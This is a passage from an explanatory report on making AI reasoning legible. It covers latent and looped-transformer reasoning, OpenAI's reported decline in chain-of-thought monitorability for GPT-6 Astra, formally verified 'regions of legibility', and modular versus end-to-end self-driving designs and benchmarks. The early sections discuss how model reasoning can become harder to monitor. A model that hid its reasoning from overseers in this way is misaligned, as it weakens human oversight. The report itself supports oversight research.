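Other researchers are more optimistic. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's vectors contain meaningful steps, and that small edits to the vectors can improve its answers. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a model to translate its own vectors into text. On tasks that combine images and language, the model scored higher than before while writing fewer tokens. But the translation could leave out causes of the answer, as a written chain of thought can. Researchers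 could check the translation by changing a step in the vectors and seeing whether the translation and the answer change to match.

Six vectors in a small model are also much easier to search than thousands in a large one. So far, the savings in computing are clearer than any gain in accuracy. Nobody knows how readable the vectors would be in a model that relied on them for long, difficult problems.

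### GPT-6 Astra

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model from OpenAI, uses a related technique called a *looped transformer*. It sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before writing a token, so the model can do more reasoning between words. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

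OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release in September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a stronger phrase from the full safety report, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". OpenAI based its conclusion largely on adversarial tests. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. The company now wants ways to audit models without having to read their reasoning.

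OpenAI's statement doesn't attribute the decrease to looping. Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, including greater ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the safety experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard with precise technical requirements. Such a standard would be more useful than a general promise to keep reasoning legible, because companies could measure whether a new design meets it.

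### Changing the surroundings instead of the model

All these methods try to make models readable in the world as it is. In *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* (2026), Chlipala, who verified the server for the robot, proposes changing parts of the world so that machine-checkable reasoning is good enough there. He follows the example of digital chips, which let programmers ignore voltages. His "regions of legibility" would similarly keep out most of the complications of human life and nature.

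To build such a region, people would choose a part of the economy where machines can make all the decisions. They would then design the place and its machines together, so that good decisions take little computation, and write an exact interface defining what the region guarantees to the outside world. Chlipala's main example is a factory with no workers inside. Its software wouldn't need to understand speech or predict where a person might step. Robots could follow fixed paths with easily detected markers, so they might not need cameras.

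Suppose a factory floor is divided into a grid, and a robot may occupy a square only while it has that square reserved. If the system never reserves a square for two robots at once, they can't collide, no matter how many there are. This proof doesn't depend on how the robots choose their routes. An unreadable neural network could choose them, because a bad route would waste time but wouldn't cause a collision.

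Checking tools could read the region, but people might not be able to. Chlipala would let the factory's software improve itself and use programming languages that people can't understand, as long as a program can check the proof that it still obeys the interface. People would then need to understand only the outer interface and the physical assumptions beneath it, since linked proofs remove the need to trust the inner specifications. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, another of his essays, points out that this can save a lot of reading, because a program's specification might take a page while the definition of the language it uses could fill a book.

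### Which tasks could people enclose?

The reservation rule works because nothing moves on the floor without a reservation. A region therefore suits work where materials arrive in a standard form and people can measure the result. A factory that assembles circuit boards from standard parts comes close to this. A sawmill is a harder case because every log has different knots, so the machines have to examine the wood, probably with a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A hospital ward is a poor candidate because the patients have to be inside the region.

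Breakdowns can also make the map inaccurate, as when a robot drops a bolt on a path. The machines then need a safe way to stop or a more flexible system that can handle surprises. Chlipala accepts that sabotage could force a region back to less readable methods such as deep learning, and an ordinary accident could do the same. Heavy machinery would also bring back the stray heat and vibration that Whitney described.

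Software is probably the easiest thing to enclose. In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, Chlipala imagines a program that can raise a number to any power. It detects that half its requests are for the 13th power and requests a special version that needs only five multiplications. The new version should give the same answers as the old one, so nobody has to ask a person what it should do.

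*Simpler User Interfaces in an AI Future* extends this argument to a region's users. If those users are programs, a service can require proof that they use it correctly, which it can't require of people. This works for users whose code a tool can analyse. Current AI agents are mostly large neural networks, about which tools can prove very little, so the service would have to check each request instead of the agent that sends it.

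### Who writes the outer specification?

Chlipala concedes that writing down the requirements for a whole region would remain "at least as hard as usual". A factory's specification would have to describe its products and forbid harms such as poisonous gas leaking through the walls. An owner writing it alone would want to cover output and cost, but could easily leave out the limits on noise at night that neighbours might want. Regulators could represent the neighbours, but they would need engineers to turn the rules into mathematics and some way to check that the result matches their intent.

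A reader of Chlipala's essay who had worked on very large corporate projects replied that their lists of requirements grew to thousands of entries and were never fully consistent. If two requirements contradict, no factory can meet both, so the attempted proof will at least fail. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because a promise that applies only under impossible conditions is true of every factory, so the proof succeeds even though it guarantees nothing.

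Even a very incomplete specification can be useful against attackers, as Chlipala argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*. Suppose engineers prove that a service for adding positive numbers outputs only positive numbers. An attacker who could make it run any code could make it output zero. Since the proof shows that it can't output zero, it also rules out this kind of attack, although the specification doesn't mention attackers. But the proof doesn't rule out a bug or a weaker attack that changes one positive answer to another. A specification can also omit a whole kind of behaviour, such as leaking secrets through the time a program takes to reply.

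*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recommends formal proof as one layer of protection among several, because the specification may not match the world. Chlipala himself expects people to give the most capable AI systems so much freedom to plan that nobody could concisely specify everything they should do. The factory's walls would limit what such a system could do inside them, but a planner working outside would still need monitoring, and its written reasoning would remain valuable for that.

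## Self-driving cars, where both designs are in use

Engineers have built self-driving cars from separate modules, from a single neural network, and from mixtures of the two. In a simulator, they can also replace one part of a car's software and leave the rest unchanged, so driving offers unusually direct tests of how much a boundary between modules hurts performance.

### What passes between the parts of a modular car

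A modular self-driving car works in stages. *Perception* software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects. Each entry usually has a type, such as "cyclist", and a three-dimensional box giving the object's position, size and heading. *Tracking* matches the boxes from one moment to the next to give each object a speed and a history. *Prediction* uses each history to estimate the object's likely paths over the next few seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of everything else, and *control* turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Stanley, which won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, had about thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

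When a modular self-driving car makes a mistake, engineers can check whether an object's bounding box was missing or its predicted path was wrong. But a box leaves out a cyclist's raised arm, a car's brake lights and, often, the perception software's confidence. A list of boxes also leaves out reflections, such as headlights on a wall at night, which can reveal a car that is still out of sight.

Tampuu and colleagues also describe how much work an unusual object can create. If a ball rolls into a residential street, the car should slow down, because a child may follow. On a motorway, braking hard for the ball may be more dangerous than hitting it. The perception engineers must first add "ball" to the list of object types, and the planning engineers must then give it a different cost on each kind of road.

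A better module doesn't always make a car drive better, just as a speech recogniser that gets more words right could reverse the meaning of more film reviews. Researchers usually test prediction software on error-free bounding boxes around other road users, and score how close the predicted paths are to the real ones. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that a higher score may not improve the driving.

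### Learning the whole job

End-to-end driving is older than Stanley. In 1989, a network called ALVINN, with 29 hidden units, steered a vehicle using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a smaller range-finder image. Most later end-to-end systems learn by imitating recorded drives. If the drivers always stayed in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of how to get back there from the edge. Engineers can create such examples by shifting and rotating the recorded images, as if the car had drifted, and pairing them with the steering that would correct the drift.

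*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid it calls "modular end-to-end". The best-known example is UniAD, from 2023, which has separate modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting the paths of other road users, and predicting which space they will occupy. The modules pass each other learned lists of numbers, so the information they share isn't limited to boxes around objects, but they also produce outputs people can read. Training adjusts the modules together to improve the final plan.

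### Why a good prediction can be bad driving

An *open-loop* test compares a system's planned path with the path a human took in a recorded drive. The car never acts on its plan. In a *closed-loop* test, the car carries out its plan, so its actions change what happens next.

Suppose a planner steers 5 cm too far right every half-second. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error after half a second is always 5 cm. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, so the car is a metre off course after ten seconds and may encounter views that were not in its training recordings.

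*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds other reasons for disagreement. An open-loop test penalises a car for passing an obstacle safely on the left if the human driver passed on the right, and its recorded traffic can't react to the car. A closed-loop score depends on the simulator and on the controller that carries out the plan.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ widely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven systems. UniAD's planned positions were the closest to the human driver's, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but its closed-loop score was the second worst, at 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best closed-loop score, 65.9. Earlier work had shown that a simple network could match the best open-loop results using only the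 car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

Even within one system, the version that best matches recorded driving may not drive best. *Senna-2* (2026) reports its lowest open-loop error after the first of three training stages, but better closed-loop driving after all three. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), the version that copied the recorded control commands most closely drove significantly worse than the full system.

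Newer open-loop tests also score safety and progress, and they predict driving performance better. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between scores on one such test, NAVSIM, and scores on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of closed-loop tests in a simulator. But SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, where its cautious driving lost it points for being slow.

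Closed-loop tests can also give conflicting results. On the benchmark in *DriveE2E* (2025), UniAD had the best closed-loop score of five systems, while another system, VAD, had the best open-loop score.

### Replacing only the planner

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested a single boundary in a closed loop. It kept UniAD's perception and forecasts unchanged and replaced the learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones. The new planners received only UniAD's outputs, the route instruction and the car's own motion, so they had no detailed map. The tests ran in a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recordings and adds other cars. The simulator's score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the car completes with how safely and smoothly it plans to drive.

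UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen replacements scored higher and seven scored lower, mostly by small margins. The best replacement, which scored 41.8, searches for a path around stationary objects, then adjusts the steering and speed while checking where each moving vehicle is likely to be. Another planner with the same adjustment step scored 41.0, so the best result probably wasn't luck.

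The gain depended on what the added car was doing:

| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best hand-written planner | Difference (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

The hand-written planner brought no improvement when other cars steered towards its car, because it could only plan around the paths UniAD forecast, and those didn't include the turn.

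This is good evidence that UniAD's learned planner made poor use of its perception, but much weaker evidence against learned planners in general, because UniAD dates from 2023 and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also adds only cars and does not penalize using the oncoming lane.

Look also ran the planners in an open-loop test. The one that drove best in the simulator came only sixth of the sixteen there.

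### A controller that steered for the model

On Bench2Drive, a controller turns each planned path into steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this controller often steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the path. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames.

They switched this feature off and ran UniAD and VAD again on ten routes. UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A program that used no camera input, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next route point scored 48.6, so the original test hardly distinguished either system from simple route-following. Ten routes is a small sample, but a drop of this size casts doubt on comparisons that use the original controller, including the correlation with NAVSIM. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also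 noticed that UniAD's planner made little use of its perception module's output, which fits Look's result.

Even with a fixed controller, Bench2Drive covers a narrow range of driving. Its 220 routes are only about 150 metres long and run through towns that also appear in the systems' training data, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

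### Joint training and better examples

Closed-loop tests of joint training give mixed results. In *DiffE2E* (2025), training perception and planning together from the start gave a driving score of 18.2, while training them in two stages gave 82.9. In *BEVDriver* (2025), training a perception network that had been kept fixed raised route completion by 5%. These results, each from one test of one system, could both be right if perception has to be trained on its own task before joint training can improve it, as with Glasmachers's robot.

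Training examples can matter as much as the design. Many systems that drive in simulators learn by imitating a program that has access to the position of everything in the simulated town. The program may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whom a learner with only cameras and lidar can't detect. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed the program so that it reacted only to what the learner could sense. With the same network and the same amount of data, the learner's score on routes of about two kilometres rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive's short routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

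The final system, which also had a better network and more data, scored 95 on Bench2Drive, 8 points above the previous best. It is end-to-end, but it was trained to imitate a hand-written planner, so its success depends partly on a modular design with perfect perception.

Some systems keep a hand-written rule for one part of the job. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrained openpilot, a driver-assistance system, in a closed loop. Openpilot's steering improved, but front collisions stayed between 12 and 18 in 433 scenes, because braking still relied on an estimate of the vehicle ahead and a rule for reacting to it. The training included no target for braking, so the result doesn't show whether openpilot could have learned to brake better.

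### What the companies build

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combines the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the main parts of its model exchange learned lists of numbers, and the parts can all be trained together to reduce the error in the final output. One part combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions. Another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that looks clear. The model also produces readable descriptions of objects and road layouts, which Waymo uses to run simulations, grade the driving, and check each planned path before the car follows it.

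A checker needs readable objects so that it can use their distances to work out whether the car can stop in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and can then slow down by 6 metres per second every second. It covers 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and 15²/(2 × 6), or 18.75 metres, while braking. The checker can therefore reject any plan that would bring the car within about 26 metres of a stationary object at that speed.

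Waymo explains this design in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company found that a large collection of small modules became "unmaintainable at scale", so it now uses fewer, larger models. But it rejects a single network that goes straight from images to steering, because people would struggle to understand its failures. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, similarly argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models make things up, and a car can't start over when they do.

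Waymo describes its checker as independent, but the checker is partly learned and uses signals from the same model that plans the path. If that model misses a pedestrian, the plan and the check could both fail.

Tesla has gone further in removing boundaries between modules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, explained why in a post that qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first, but argues that nobody has a good definition of what should pass between perception, prediction and planning. He also argues that a car can learn human values from data more easily than people can write them down. For example, drivers decide every day how long to wait behind a delivery van before crossing a solid line to pass it, but few could state the rule they use.

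Wayve, a British company that supplies car makers, also relies on one large network. *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives generalisation as the main reason. The company says its system can adapt to new cars and cities in weeks.

Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in 2016 that a modular design needs far fewer training examples than an end-to-end one. According to a post on an investors' forum, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), the company now calls its design a "compound AI system" with end-to-end perception. The post interprets this as a modular system in which networks trained end to end have replaced some modules, while ordinary code still connects the modules and enforces limits. A forum post is weak evidence of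 what software Mobileye's cars run.

These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and each company has a commercial interest in its approach. Waymo benefits if driverless cars need years of careful engineering, and newer companies benefit if they don't. The designs may also be more similar than the arguments suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo now trains its model end to end, as Tesla does. Waymo most emphasises the readable outputs and the separate check.

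*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) proposes twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing a design. The design they recommend fully or partly matches the one used in seven of ten existing systems. This shows that the questions often predict what builders chose, but not that the chosen design drove better than another would have.

### Crashes per mile

The next table combines figures from Waymo's 2025 post, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, EVWire and Fortune (2026). FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, requires a person to watch the road.

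| Fleet | Miles | Human supervision | Result | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | well over 100 million | no driver in the car | serious-injury crashes at under a tenth of the human rate | the company |
| Tesla FSD, US and Canada | about 4.4 billion | driver | 830 major collisions | the company |
| Tesla FSD, motorways in five European countries | 26 million | driver | no collisions | the company |
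| Tesla robotaxis in Austin | about 800,000 (estimate) | an employee on board for most of the period | 14 crashes | press count |

Crash rates depend heavily on what counts as a crash. Tesla's cars had one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, while its robotaxis had one crash per 57,000 miles, about 93 times as often. The robotaxi count includes minor crashes and covers only one city. It is also based on just 14 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 miles.

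The comparison group also affects the result. Electrek reports that Tesla compares its 5.3 million miles with 660,000 for the average US driver, which makes FSD look eight times as safe. But the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery", points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old, while Teslas are newer and have automatic emergency braking.

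Tesla's European figures use a better comparison, between FSD and Teslas that people drove themselves with the safety features on. On motorways, the cars people drove themselves had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles. At that rate, FSD would have had eight or nine collisions in its 26 million miles, and the chance of none would be less than one in 1,000, so luck probably doesn't explain why it had none. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and they may drive themselves in bad weather or heavy traffic. Zecar advises caution until someone outside Tesla has verified the figures.

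Driver supervision makes the software's own safety hard to measure. If the software alone would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevented 99% of them, the fleet would have one every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's figure. Much safer software with less attentive drivers could produce the same figure.

Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, so its figures reflect the software more directly. But its post gives few details of the human drivers it compares its cars with. The total of 200 million miles that Waymo reported in August 2026 is also too small to show much about deaths. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its rate is lower.

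None of these figures show whether one architecture is safer than another. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and they operate only in areas the company has prepared. Tesla's rely mainly on cameras and drive in far more places. A fair test would give both designs the same car, sensors, maps and routes, and change only the software's structure. Look could do this in a simulator because replacing the planner required only a code change.

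### What regulators and standards ask for

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, so a company doesn't need federal approval of its driving software before using it on the road. Since 2021, the federal road-safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Some states require permits. European countries approve a system before drivers can use it, as the five countries in Tesla's figures did.

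Safety standards require more detailed evidence. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a software error. Its guidance recommends small software components with small interfaces, which suits a modular design better than one large network. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun shining into a camera. UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim.

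The builder of a modular car can give each part its own requirement, such as detecting a pedestrian at 50 metres, and test it separately. The builder still has to test the whole car, because accidents can happen even when every part works. For a single network, nearly all the evidence of safety has to come from whole-car tests, in simulation and on the road. The builder of a hybrid with a separate checker can argue that the checker will stop certain dangerous plans, whatever the network proposes, but the strength of that argument depends on how good the checker's information about the road is.

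### Explaining a crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The person supervising the car had been looking at a phone.

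Investigators could reconstruct this because the modules passed readable classifications and paths to one another. The readable interfaces hadn't prevented the crash, but engineers could use them to identify which rule to change.

After a car driven by a single network hits a pedestrian, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data with the pedestrian removed. If the planned path stays the same, the network probably wasn't reacting to her. They may still not know whether it failed to detect her or detected her and drove on. They can add similar scenes to the training data, but must then check that the retrained network hasn't become worse in other situations.

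A hybrid can show a box around a pedestrian, but this doesn't prove the planner used it, since the planner also receives learned numbers that nobody can interpret. Running a different planner on the same boxes can help settle the question. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of Look's simulated drives. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route, so the boxes and forecasts were good enough to avoid a crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look couldn't tell whether perception or planning was at fault.
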